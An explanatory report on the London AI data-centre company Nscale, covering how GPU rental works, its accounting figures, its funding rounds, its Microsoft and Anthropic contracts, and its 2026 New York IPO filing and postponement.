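# Nscale's 2026 filing to list on the New York Stock Exchange, and its postponement

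## How renting out AI chips works, and what a company discloses before it lists

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the Nvidia chips inside them to businesses that train and run AI models. On 18 September 2026 it filed to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. It reported revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, 2026). By early December it had postponed its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, until 2027, most likely in March, according to East Money's *UK AI Cloud Provider Nscale Postpones IPO to 2027* (2026). As of 6 December its shares have no public price.

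### The business, step by step

Nscale is a neocloud, the trade's term for a company whose main business is renting out computing power for AI. The general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host many other kinds of service, such as payroll software and video. The US Senate's lobbying register (2026) lists Nscale as a "Neocloud company". Nscale sells time on graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models.

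The work starts with land and electricity, and electricity is harder to get. A single large site can need as much power as a city. Nscale's filing lists access to reliable, large-scale power and long development times among the constraints on the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Companies can get around a slow grid connection by generating power on site. Nscale intends to do this at Monarch, its planned campus in West Virginia, and run the campus independently of the local grid.

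Next the company needs a building, which it can put up itself or share. Renting space in a shared data centre, known as colocation, gets chips running sooner but gives the tenant less control over long-term costs, as Sacra's *Nscale owns entire AI stack* explains in discussing Lambda, a rival. Nscale does both. When it filed, it had five sites running in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, four of them shared with other organisations, as Deutscher reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026). The sites it is building for itself are expensive. Deutscher puts the cost of a single 200-megawatt data centre in Ward County, Texas, at $1.85 billion.

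The GPUs come next, with the servers, cabling and cooling around them. Accountants class spending on chips, buildings and power equipment as capital expenditure because these assets last for years.

A customer may sign a contract before any of this exists, and lenders prefer this. When Nscale announced a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs, it said the money would go towards clusters (large groups of linked chips) for customers who had already signed. The contracts Nscale was showing to investors in early September ran for 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Many neocloud contracts are also "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. A customer may also hold a termination right, which lets it leave if the neocloud fails to meet stated conditions, such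 as a deadline for raising the money.

Finally, the company switches the cluster on, the customer tests and accepts it, and billing begins. According to Sacra, some Nscale customers pay for whole servers or clusters that nobody else uses, while others share machines and pay per token, a small chunk of text that AI models process or generate.

Under one of Nscale's agreements with its largest customer, the AI developer Anthropic, the service term for each block of capacity starts only once Anthropic has accepted that block, according to EconoTimes. Until then, the neocloud pays for land, construction, chips and interest, and the customer may owe nothing. Take-or-pay terms protect the neocloud if a customer leaves chips idle, but not if the neocloud finishes late. Nscale must first raise at least $30 billion to build the capacity that Anthropic has agreed to rent for $44.6 billion over six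 years, according to East Money.

Neoclouds measure capacity in megawatts because a site's power supply limits how much equipment it can run, whichever generation of chip the owner installs. A count of chips is less useful because it mixes old ones with new ones that do several times the work. At the end of August Nscale had 1.37 gigawatts (1,370 megawatts) of "active and contracted" capacity, which combines what is running with what it has promised to customers. Deutscher gives 461,000 GPUs on the same basis, or about three kilowatts a chip, presumably including a share of the server around it. Nscale had deployed 25,000 GPUs by then. It also cites 10 gigawatts of potential power across its sites, but that is a much looser figure because it includes land and power supply on which Nscale might build one day.

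Nscale covers the gap between spending and billing with share sales and debt, and two kinds of debt recur in its history. With a delayed-draw term loan, the lender pays out an agreed sum in stages as a project advances, so Nscale can draw money as it installs hardware, as City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* explains. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms, often at a discount to the price other investors pay in the IPO.

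### What the accounting terms measure

The same five types of figure appear in almost every account of Nscale's finances, and they can differ greatly for the same contract. A hypothetical contract shows how.

Suppose a small neocloud signs its only customer on 1 January. The customer will rent a cluster for five years at $20 million a year, and may leave after the fourth year without penalty. The company rents a hall, spends $50 million on chips, and hands over the working cluster on 1 July. The empty hall costs it $1 million in the first half of the year. From July, power, rent and staff cost $4 million a year.

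Total contract value is all the money customers would pay over the full life of signed contracts, including for capacity the company has not yet built. Here it is already $100 million on the day of signing, when the hall is still empty.

Remaining performance obligations are an accounting measure of contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned. They include only revenue the customer has committed to, so the optional fifth year, worth $20 million, is excluded and the figure on the day of signing is $80 million. After paying for chips and running costs, but before interest, the company has $29 million left if the customer stays for all five years and $13 million if it leaves after four.

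Recognised revenue is what the company has earned by delivering the service. By 31 December it has delivered six months of service, so it books $10 million in revenue, and its remaining performance obligations fall to $70 million. If the customer had paid three years' rent in advance in July, the company would have more cash but the same revenue.

The other two figures come from subtracting costs from that revenue. Say the company pays $4 million in interest over the year and gives its staff shares worth $2 million. It also spreads the chips' $50 million cost over the five years it expects to use them, a charge known as depreciation. For half a year's use, that charge is $5 million.

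| First year of the invented company | $ million |
|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | 10 |
| Power, rent and staff | −3 |
| **Adjusted earnings** | **7** |
| Depreciation of the chips | −5 |
| Interest | −4 |
| Shares given to staff | −2 |
| **Net loss** | **−4** |

Net loss is a company's result after all its costs. Adjusted earnings leave out some costs, usually interest, tax, depreciation and share awards, but each company chooses which. A company can therefore report adjusted earnings of $7 million and a net loss of $4 million for the same year.

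The adjusted figure can be useful because it shows whether a running cluster covers its operating costs. It also leaves out depreciation, which depends on a guess about how long chips stay useful. If the company had assumed four years instead of five, its net loss would have been $5.25 million, even with identical operations. But a neocloud spends most of its money on chips, so the adjusted figure leaves out its largest cost.

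Neither figure measures cash flow. The company paid out $57 million during the year and collected $10 million, so it needed $47 million in outside funding. If it signs a larger contract the next year, the shortfall will grow, and the net loss may well grow too, even if both contracts turn out to be good. A company with bad contracts would look much the same at this stage, so early losses are weak evidence of whether a neocloud's business works.

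Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted total contract value at the end of August, of which $2.6 billion was active, according to EconoTimes. Dividing that total by the average contract length gives about $18 billion a year, a figure The Energy Mag calls illustrative, not a revenue forecast. Contracts count toward the total once they are signed, which can be years before a chip switches on, as *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* in The Next Web notes.

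### How a US listing proceeds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first hires banks, known as underwriters, to run the sale. Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan by 3 February 2026, according to *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (Wang and Vinn, 2026). On 17 February, Nscale sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The prospectus, which companies file on Form S-1, sets out the business, its accounts and its risks. SEC staff read the draft and send back questions, and the company answers with a revised draft, without competitors or the press seeing either. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, but give no opinion on whether the shares are worth buying.

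Nscale took seven months to go from its first draft to the public filing, and sent in three revised drafts, in May, June and August. Beta Technologies, which makes electric aircraft, took eleven weeks in 2025, with two revisions. Nscale had more to rewrite because it reorganised under a new parent company in May and signed its Anthropic contract in August.

A company's public filing gives outsiders their first look at its accounts. Nscale's filing contained two years of audited results, results for the half-year to June and the terms of its largest customer contracts. Most companies must show three audited years, but US law lets newer and smaller issuers that qualify as "emerging growth companies" show two and disclose less about executive pay. Nscale left blank the number of shares, the proceeds, the banks' fees and the price range, which a company proposes for its shares shortly before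 the offering. Such blanks are standard in a first public filing, as 24/7 Wall St. explains in *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026).

The company fills them in by amendment. Investors wait for the amendment with the price range, because it gives the first official indication of what the company and its banks think the whole business is worth. A round of investor meetings, called the roadshow, follows. By law it cannot start until at least 15 days after the public filing. The banks collect orders during the roadshow and use them to judge whether the range was too high or too low. When the meetings are over, the company and the banks set the final price, usually in the evening, and trading opens the next day. By then the SEC has declared the registration effective and the exchange has certified the shares for listing. Existing holders normally promise not to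 sell for a while afterwards. At Nscale, the directors, executives and nearly all other holders are to wait 180 days.

This process can take less than a month. Alliance Laundry, which makes washing machines, filed publicly on 12 September 2025 and amended its prospectus twice. It received the SEC's notice of effectiveness on 30 September and the exchange's certificate on 7 October, 25 days after filing. Andersen, a tax advisory firm, filed a week after Alliance Laundry and took 87 days to get its certificate, a period that included a long federal government shutdown.

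Nscale has completed the confidential draft and the public filing. On 6 December it was 79 days past the public filing, which is slow but not unheard of. At the same stage, however, Andersen was days from its certificate, while Nscale had not named a price range. Rijo had also found the range blank in mid-November. Nscale still has to hold formal investor meetings, set a price and begin trading. Before the offering closes, Nscale Limited must also re-register as a public company, Nscale plc, which is a legal formality.

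The delay will also give investors more recent accounts. US rules limit how old the accounts in a prospectus may be, and those in the September filing end at 30 June. To list in March 2027, Nscale would have to add audited results for the whole of 2026.

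## 2024 to March 2026: From bitcoin mining to a $14.6 billion valuation

### Out of Arkon Energy

Nscale began as part of Arkon Energy, a bitcoin miner based in Melbourne. Josh Payne, an Australian who had worked in coal mining before he turned to cryptocurrency, started Arkon with Nathan Townsend. The two founded Nscale as a spin-off in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale founding director exits AI infrastructure provider*, and Payne is Nscale's chief executive.

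A bitcoin miner earns new coins by running machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. Anyone can buy the machines, and a coin sells for the same price whoever mined it, so a miner's survival depends largely on cheap electricity. Miners learn to find power that nobody nearby is using, and to house and cool thousands of machines in inexpensive buildings. A neocloud needs the same skills but can't use the mining machines, because their chips can do only the calculation that bitcoin requires.

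Arkon's main business was in North America, where it had 300 megawatts of data centres and hosting, according to *Nscale*, a company profile from 2024. None of the five sites Nscale was running in September 2026 was there, so the American business seems to have contributed experience more than buildings. Nscale's first site, at Glomfjord in northern Norway, has 30 megawatts of hydroelectric power and room to double. Nscale houses its computers there in modular units, a method it acquired in mid-2024 by buying Kontena, a specialist. Prefabricated units arrive in months, whereas a conventional data centre takes two to three years, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

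Mining prepares a company poorly for other parts of the work. A miner can switch off its machines when power is expensive and lose only the coins it would have earned in those hours. A developer training an AI model may have thousands of linked chips working on a single job, and a fault in a few can interrupt it. Nscale hired people with experience of this work. Its president of AI infrastructure, Nidhi Chappell, used to run AI infrastructure at Microsoft, according to The Information.

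Nscale took longer to separate from Arkon than its founding date suggests. It was still winding down its own bitcoin mining in December 2024, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Wikipedia's *NScale*. By October 2025 Arkon's website had gone, and Computer Weekly could not tell whether the company still existed. Arkon did still exist, and Rijo found in the prospectus that the May 2026 reorganisation put Arkon Energy Pty Ltd under the same new parent as Nscale's main holding company. Anyone who buys Nscale shares in New York will therefore also own part of whatever remains of Arkon.

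### Aker and the funding rounds

According to Caproasia, investors put in $30 million of seed money in December 2023, before the company was called Nscale, and $155 million in a Series A round a year later. Caproasia lists Sandton Capital Partners among the backers. These sums were small for the industry, and the Series A would have paid for only about a twelfth of the data centre that Nscale is now building in Ward County, Texas.

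Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, brought larger sums. In July 2025 Aker and Nscale agreed to build a data centre at Kvandal, near Narvik in the Norwegian Arctic, with each owning half. They hoped that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would be the customer, and OpenAI named the project after its own data centre programme, Stargate. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt site, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026 and another 290 megawatts to follow.

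The partners had committed only about $1 billion, for a first phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the planned capacity, according to Aker's notice to investors, which FinancialReports reproduces. They would contribute at least $250 million of that as equity, split equally, and later phases depended on finding customers. OpenAI had not signed up as a customer, saying only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees in advance to buy a project's output.

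Aker then bought into Nscale itself, leading a $1.1 billion Series B round that Nscale announced on 25 September 2025. Nvidia, Nscale's chip supplier, also took part, as did the network equipment maker Nokia and the investment firm Point72. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). The land was the plot for the Norwegian data centre.

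If 9.3% of Nscale cost $285 million, the whole company was worth about $3.1 billion. That estimate is uncertain because the two sides had to agree on a value for the land. Aker's stake could also rise to 12.2%, according to Particle.news' *Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion Series B Led by Aker*. If Aker owed nothing more for the increase, the implied value would be closer to $2.3 billion.

Days later Nscale raised another $433 million through a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". Investors in a SAFE pay upfront and receive shares at the next funding round, at a price tied to that round. Nscale named Dell, Nvidia, Nokia and funds managed by Blue Owl among the backers.

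On 9 March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $2 billion Series C round at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Aker and 8090 Industries, an American investment firm, led the round.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead or main backers | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Series A | $155 million | Sandton Capital Partners and others | Not published |
| September 2025 | Series B | $1.1 billion | Aker (lead) | About $3.1 billion, implied by Aker's stake |
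| October 2025 | SAFE | $433 million | Blue Owl funds, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia | Left to the next round |
| March 2026 | Series C | $2 billion, including the SAFE | Aker and 8090 Industries (leads) | $14.6 billion |

The Series C total includes the SAFE, so the new money in March came to less than $1.6 billion, and some of that may not have been cash. Aker contributed both cash and its half of the Norwegian venture, according to *Aker Participates in Nscale's Series C Funding Round* (2026), a notice from Aker's law firm, Skadden.

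Including the seed money, the rounds total about $3.3 billion. In March, Computer Weekly gave a total of just over $4.9 billion, which matches the last three rounds plus Nscale's $1.4 billion GPU-backed loan. That sum would count the SAFE twice and treat debt as equity.

### From $3.1 billion to $14.6 billion

Nscale's valuation rose by about $11.5 billion in less than six months. New money accounts for at most $2 billion of that. Aker's half of the Norwegian venture probably added only a little, since each partner had planned to start with about $125 million of equity. Most of the increase came from higher expectations of Nscale's future earnings.

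Nscale's revenue in 2025 was $33 million, so the Series C investors valued it at more than 440 times its previous year's revenue. They were paying for orders and building plans. On 15 October 2025, three weeks after the Series B, Nscale had announced a deal to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs. By March 2026 it also had more than 1.3 gigawatts of data centres in development, and Computer Weekly attributes much of the valuation to these projects.

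Investors were also considering Nscale's plans in West Virginia. A week after the Series C, Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIP), which held the rights to acquire the land for the Monarch campus there. On the same day, Nscale announced a letter of intent from Microsoft to rent chips at the campus, according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026). Letters of intent usually do not commit either side to a deal.

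The Information saw the forecasts that Goldman Sachs had prepared for Nscale's fundraising. They projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming the AIP purchase went through. The $14.6 billion valuation was about half the 2027 figure, which made it cheap for an investor who believed the forecasts.

Nscale now looks very unlikely to meet its forecast for 2026, which would require almost ten times as much revenue in the second half of the year as in the first. The figure for 2027 was hard to believe even in March, because Nscale's own timetable had Monarch reaching two gigawatts only in the first half of 2028.

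8090 Industries, one of the two lead investors, also had an interest in the West Virginia deal. AIP was seven weeks old when Nscale agreed to buy it, and was formed by a merger between 8090 and the site's developer, Fidelis New Energy, according to The Information. 8090 therefore had a second reason to want Nscale well funded, which makes the price weaker evidence of what a buyer with no other stake in the company would pay. That alone does not make the valuation wrong, and experienced trading firms such as Citadel and Jane Street took part in the same round.

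### What became of the OpenAI projects

Nscale had said the Series B money would help build data centres for Stargate Norway and its British counterpart, Stargate UK. OpenAI stepped back from both within six weeks of the Series C.

OpenAI never concluded an agreement with Nscale in Norway. It had wanted about half of the 230 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft took the space instead, agreeing in April 2026 to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at Narvik on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

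Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC the company still expects to use the site, but as a customer of Microsoft. Builders were at work at Kvandal in July 2026, and the data centre is due to open in 2027, according to Mehammer (2026), in *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap*. The original plan was to have 100,000 chips in place there by the end of 2026.

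By then Aker no longer owned half of the project. As part of the Series C, it had exchanged its share of the venture for a larger stake in Nscale, whose biggest plans were in the United States. Nscale took over the Norwegian sites entirely. The change of customer at Narvik did Nscale little immediate harm, since the building has a wealthy tenant, but it made the company more dependent on Microsoft.

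The British project has no such replacement. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, around the time of President Trump's visit to Britain. They planned to install 8,000 GPUs in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). On 9 April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, citing regulation and the cost of energy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before its own stock market listing.

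The project may not have advanced far before it was paused. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never been to the main site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). People familiar with the preparations told the newspaper that the government had hurriedly pressed Nscale and OpenAI to work together so it would have something to announce during the visit. Official records showed no meeting between either company and the local authority, according to ITHome's *UK Stargate Project Exposed as an Empty Promise* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to the area. OpenAI repeated its April statement that it continues to explore the project and will proceed when conditions are right, but gave no date.

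Nscale did find a customer for another of its British sites, a London data centre that Google is to take over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, which cites Bloomberg.

### New directors and a software company

Townsend, Payne's co-founder at both companies, and Barry Kupferberg, an investment banker, left Nscale's board on 8 October 2025, two weeks after the Series B announcement. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, was one of two new directors. Nscale told Computer Weekly that the changes were connected with closing the round, but did not explain why a founder had left. Lead investors commonly ask for a board seat, and there is no public evidence of a quarrel. At least two more directors, Philippe Sachs and Jing Yin, left on 25 February 2026, according to the company register at Companies House.

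At the time of the Series C, Nscale filled the gaps on its board with three much better-known people: Sheryl Sandberg, a former chief operating officer of Meta; Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the boards of Costco and Berkshire Hathaway; and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta. They joined Payne, Eriksen, Rael Nurick and Jacob Leschly.

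The timing suggests preparation for the listing, since Nscale had sent its confidential draft prospectus to the SEC three weeks earlier. Decker knows how the boards of large American public companies work, and Clegg knows governments, which must approve data centres. Sandberg has also helped promote Nscale. According to The Next Web, she has said that the company and Payne remind her of early Facebook. None of the three made a career in building power plants or data centres, so Nscale still relies on its executives and contractors for that.

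Nscale's last large addition before the public filing was a software business. On 30 July 2026 it said it would buy Anyscale, whose founders created Ray, a widely used program that divides an AI job among many machines. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) gives the price as about $1.65 billion, citing a Bloomberg report that quoted a person familiar with the deal. That is fifty times Nscale's 2025 revenue and more than all the new money in the Series C.

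Nscale (2026) said the purchase would turn raw computing power into a complete AI platform and widen its customer base. A customer like Microsoft can rent bare clusters because its own engineers write the software to run them, but smaller companies often can't and are more likely to buy a service that manages the machines for them. *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal as a move up from power and buildings into software. The deal also takes Nscale further than its earlier moves did from what its founders learned in mining, where the bitcoin network was the only customer and there was no software to sell.

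## September 2025 to August 2026: The contracts with Microsoft

Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to JRJ's *$103.4 Billion in Contracts, 85% of It From Microsoft and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus. That was only about $24 million, because Nscale was still small. The orders Microsoft has signed since September 2025 are worth up to $43.8 billion, about 1,800 times as much, and Nscale still has to build most of the capacity for them.

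### What Microsoft ordered

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent chips at Loughton, in Essex, and at the Narvik site that Nscale then shared with Aker. In October it added sites in Texas and at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. The Texas deal was the companies' fourth in two months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). All four orders were for Nvidia's GB300 chips. Microsoft later also ordered chips from the next generation, Vera Rubin, for Narvik and Sines.

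| Site | GPUs ordered | Power | Reported value | Planned start | Running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, first order | 52,000 GB300 | 230 MW for the whole campus | $6.2 billion | 2027 | No |
| Narvik, second order | More than 30,000 Vera Rubin | Within the same 230 MW | – | 2027 | No |
| Sines, first order | 12,600 GB300 | About 20 MW | Part of the $14 billion for Texas | Early 2026 | Apparently yes |
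| Sines, second order | More than 66,000 Vera Rubin | 200 MW | – | – | No |
| Barstow, Texas | 104,000 GB300 | About 240 MW | Up to $14 billion, with the first Sines order | Third quarter of 2026, later 2027 | No |
| Loughton | 23,000 GB300 | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | – | Early 2027 | No; Microsoft has withdrawn |

The counts for the first four orders come from Nscale (2025), and the count for the second Narvik order comes from Nscale (2026). The larger Portuguese order needs a second building and requires Nscale to invest an extra €695 million in shared infrastructure, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*.

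Sines, in Portugal, is the only one of the four sites that appears to be operating for Microsoft. When Nscale filed in September 2026, it had a site running in Portugal but none in Texas or England, and builders were still working at Narvik in July. If all 12,600 chips at Sines are switched on, they make up about half of the 25,000 that Nscale had deployed by the end of August.

The Texas site belongs to Ionic Digital, a bitcoin mining company. Nscale is leasing the site's full 234 megawatts for ten years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025). Nscale originally promised to start there in the third quarter of 2026, but by March Computer Weekly was reporting the third quarter of 2027. The later date could be a misprint, but Nscale still had nothing running in Texas two weeks before the original quarter ended.

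### Adding up the totals

Nscale's announcement of 15 October 2025 gave a total of "approximately 200,000" chips across four sites, though the site figures add up to 191,600. The companies had already announced 75,000 of these, for Loughton and Narvik. The other 116,600, for Texas and Portugal, were new.

The Financial Times valued the October deal at up to $14 billion. European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* lists the first Narvik order separately, at $6.2 billion. The $14 billion probably covers only the new chips, because both figures then work out at almost exactly $120,000 a chip. That amount is the rent for each chip over the whole contract, not the price of the hardware.

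At the same rate, Loughton would have been worth about $2.8 billion and all four sites about $23 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, gave a total of up to $24 billion, which is what a full 200,000 chips would bring in. The published figures are compatible because the lower one covers what Microsoft added in October and the higher one covers everything it had ordered by then.

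The figure in the prospectus is almost twice as large because Microsoft kept ordering. JRJ's *Microsoft Gives Up Potential Nscale Expansion Worth Tens of Billions* (2026) reports that between September 2025 and April 2026 Microsoft signed statements of work, the contracts for particular projects, worth up to $43.8 billion. That is about $21 billion more than the first $23 billion. The second Narvik order is unlikely to account for the whole difference, since each of its 30,000 chips would have to bring in almost $700,000. The total almost certainly includes the second Sines order too, which would mean the 96,000 Vera Rubin chips in the two orders average about $217,000 each.

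Some of this extra money may be for the Texas order. In August 2026, before the Anthropic contract, Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips running or under contract, of which 194,000 were Vera Rubin, according to The Next Web. That leaves at most 95,000 older chips, but Microsoft alone had ordered 191,600 older chips. Nscale must have switched about half of Microsoft's chips to the newer generation or dropped them, and only the Texas order is big enough to explain the gap by itself. Switching to newer chips would also fit the later start in Texas. If Microsoft also pays more for the newer chips there, the average it pays per Vera Rubin chip falls to about $170,000.

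### Microsoft's share of revenue and the contract terms

None of the four sites was due to start before 2026, so the $24 million that Microsoft paid in 2025 was presumably for a smaller arrangement elsewhere. Nscale reported that its largest customer provided 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million, but did not name the customer. Accounting rules require a company to disclose that it depends heavily on one customer, but not to say who the customer is.

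The unnamed customer is most likely Microsoft. At $120,000 a chip over five or six years, Sines would bring in between $63 million and $76 million a quarter, so a single quarter of full operation could account for nearly all of the customer's spending. The timing also fits, because more than $100 million of the $140.6 million that Nscale earned in the half-year came in the second quarter, according to The Next Web (2026). Microsoft's share has fallen since 2025 even if the customer is another company, since Microsoft would then have provided less than half.

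Microsoft's share will probably rise again if Nscale builds what it has promised. Microsoft accounts for about 42% of Nscale's total contract value, and most of the rest comes from Anthropic, whose campus will start later. At the end of August, at least 94% of Microsoft's $43.8 billion in contracts depended on capacity that was not yet in service, because Nscale's active contracts with all customers totaled $2.6 billion.

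The Microsoft contracts end by December 2033. Nscale's ten-year lease in Texas must last until at least late 2035, so unless Microsoft renews or Nscale can leave early, Nscale will have to find another tenant for the site, whose chips will be six years old. If Microsoft's end date is fixed, starting a year late in Texas would cost Nscale more than $2 billion in rent. If Microsoft's term instead begins when it accepts the chips, as Anthropic's does, Nscale would collect the same rent later, but would have to pay for the site in the meantime.

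Much less is known about how Microsoft could end its contracts. JRJ and Li, in *AI Data Centre Upstart Nscale's IPO*, both describe conditions that would let Anthropic terminate its contract, but neither reports any prepayments, delivery deadlines, penalties or termination rights for Microsoft. Microsoft's conduct suggests it has some protection against late delivery. In October 2026, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported, it pulled out of Loughton, where it would have been the main tenant, after the expected date for grid power had slipped into the 2030s. But Microsoft may have had no contractual right to leave, and Nscale may have let it go to stay on good terms with a customer it needs elsewhere.

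Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, called a lost Microsoft deal a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). If he meant Loughton, the description is fair in financial terms, since $2.8 billion is about 6% of Microsoft's total.

### The disputed option in Texas

Nscale wants to expand in Texas to 1.2 gigawatts, five times the capacity it has leased for Microsoft. Its October 2025 announcement originally said Microsoft held an option on a second, 700-megawatt phase there, starting in late 2027. On 5 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Microsoft had turned the expansion down. Nscale corrected its announcement the same day, calling the sentence about the option a mistake.

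The two accounts cannot both be right, because Microsoft could not decline an option it never had. The prospectus gives Reuters some support. Its $43.8 billion total excludes "optional expansions", which implies that Microsoft had options at one or more sites, though not necessarily in Texas. Alternatively, the correction may be accurate but very late, if Nscale described a looser understanding as an option in 2025, when a large customer's interest helped it raise money.

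The person who spoke to Reuters said Microsoft made its decision months earlier, before Nscale filed in September, and that its existing Texas contract still stood. Citing the same source, JRJ reports that the expansion could have brought in tens of billions of dollars and that Nscale is discussing the remaining capacity with several large customers. Nscale's $103.4 billion contract total never included the expansion, so it is unchanged, but the decision affects the company's growth prospects because it now has to find other customers for most of its planned campus.

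### Why Microsoft rents

Microsoft builds its own data centres all over the world, and when it rents from Nscale, it pays for Nscale's borrowing costs and profit as well as the chips. Sacra's *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal* partly attributes the decision to rent to demand that Microsoft cannot meet quickly enough from its own data centres. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive who works on partnerships, gave a similar reason for the second Narvik order, saying it would help give European customers the AI infrastructure they need as demand grows.

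Sacra also cites clean power and capacity inside Europe, where some customers want their data to stay under local rules. Narvik has plentiful hydropower, and Nscale advertises Sines as a "sovereign" service within the EU. Neither reason explains the Texas order, which accounted for more than half of the chips in the first four orders. Nscale had a site there with about 240 megawatts of power already available. Getting that much from a grid can take years, as Loughton showed, so access to power seems to explain the Texas order better than anything specific to Europe.

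Renting also limits Microsoft's commitment. A data centre lasts for decades, but Microsoft's obligations to Nscale end by 2033, when it can reassess how much computing power it needs. If construction runs late, Microsoft can do without the capacity or look for it elsewhere, which is inconvenient but much cheaper than owning an unfinished building.

### What Nscale gains and risks

The contracts mainly help Nscale borrow. Microsoft is among the safest corporate borrowers in the world, and lenders are far more willing to finance chips that such a company has agreed to rent. Banks and Norway's export finance agency committed $790 million to Narvik, where Microsoft is the customer. Nscale (2026) also announced that it had closed a loan of up to $1.85 billion, with an investment-grade rating, for its campus in Ward County, Texas, where Barstow lies. A company with Nscale's losses would have struggled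 to get that rating on its own finances, so the rating is probably due in large part to having Microsoft as the customer.

Microsoft also took the space at Narvik that OpenAI had wanted. But Nscale needs Microsoft far more than Microsoft needs Nscale, and Microsoft has given up planned capacity several times. In March 2026 it signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, as Nscale (2026) announced, nearly twice the power of the other four sites together. By August it had dropped out and Anthropic had taken its place. Counting Loughton and, if Reuters is right, the Texas expansion, Microsoft gave up more capacity in 2026 than it has under contract with Nscale. Most of this capacity was never covered by a binding agreement, so the contract total barely fell, but the withdrawals make it unwise to treat Microsoft's letters and options as likely revenue.

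Other neoclouds depend on Microsoft too. It provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's, according to figures in JRJ and Li. CoreWeave and Nebius, both already listed in the United States, have still grown quickly, so depending on one large customer does not necessarily stop a neocloud from raising money. But if Microsoft's own construction catches up with its demand, Nscale, CoreWeave and Nebius may all lose business at about the same time and compete for the same few replacement customers. Nscale would be in the weakest position if that happened before it had finished building.

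## October 2025 to September 2026: Why Nscale chose New York over London

In January 2025 the British government said it wanted "national champions" in AI, and it soon began promoting Nscale as one. In September 2026 Nscale applied to list its shares in New York. It does not appear to have explained on the record why it chose New York over London. An unnamed source close to the company gave the nearest thing to an explanation, and the other reasons in circulation are outsiders' inferences.

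### How the plan became public

Reports of an IPO began in October 2025, the month of Microsoft's Texas order, when Caproasia wrote that Nscale was said to be planning one for 2026. On 3 February, Wang and Vinn reported that Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, but their sources said there was no timetable yet. The same two banks handled the sale of Nscale's Series C shares, so by March they had a good idea of what professional investors would pay.

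In May, AccessIPOs, a website that tracks upcoming listings, still treated the choice between London and New York as open. Nscale had sent its confidential draft to the SEC about three months earlier. The draft did not commit Nscale to a US listing, but a company planning to list only in London would have had little reason to submit one. Nscale had therefore probably settled on a US exchange by 17 February.

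Bloomberg reported in August that Nscale planned to list in the US as early as September, according to The Next Web (TNW). Data Centre Review put the amount sought at up to $3 billion. TNW's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that in early September Nscale was also seeking funding to cover the period before the IPO and still intended to list in New York. Nscale (2026) announced the public filing on 18 September.

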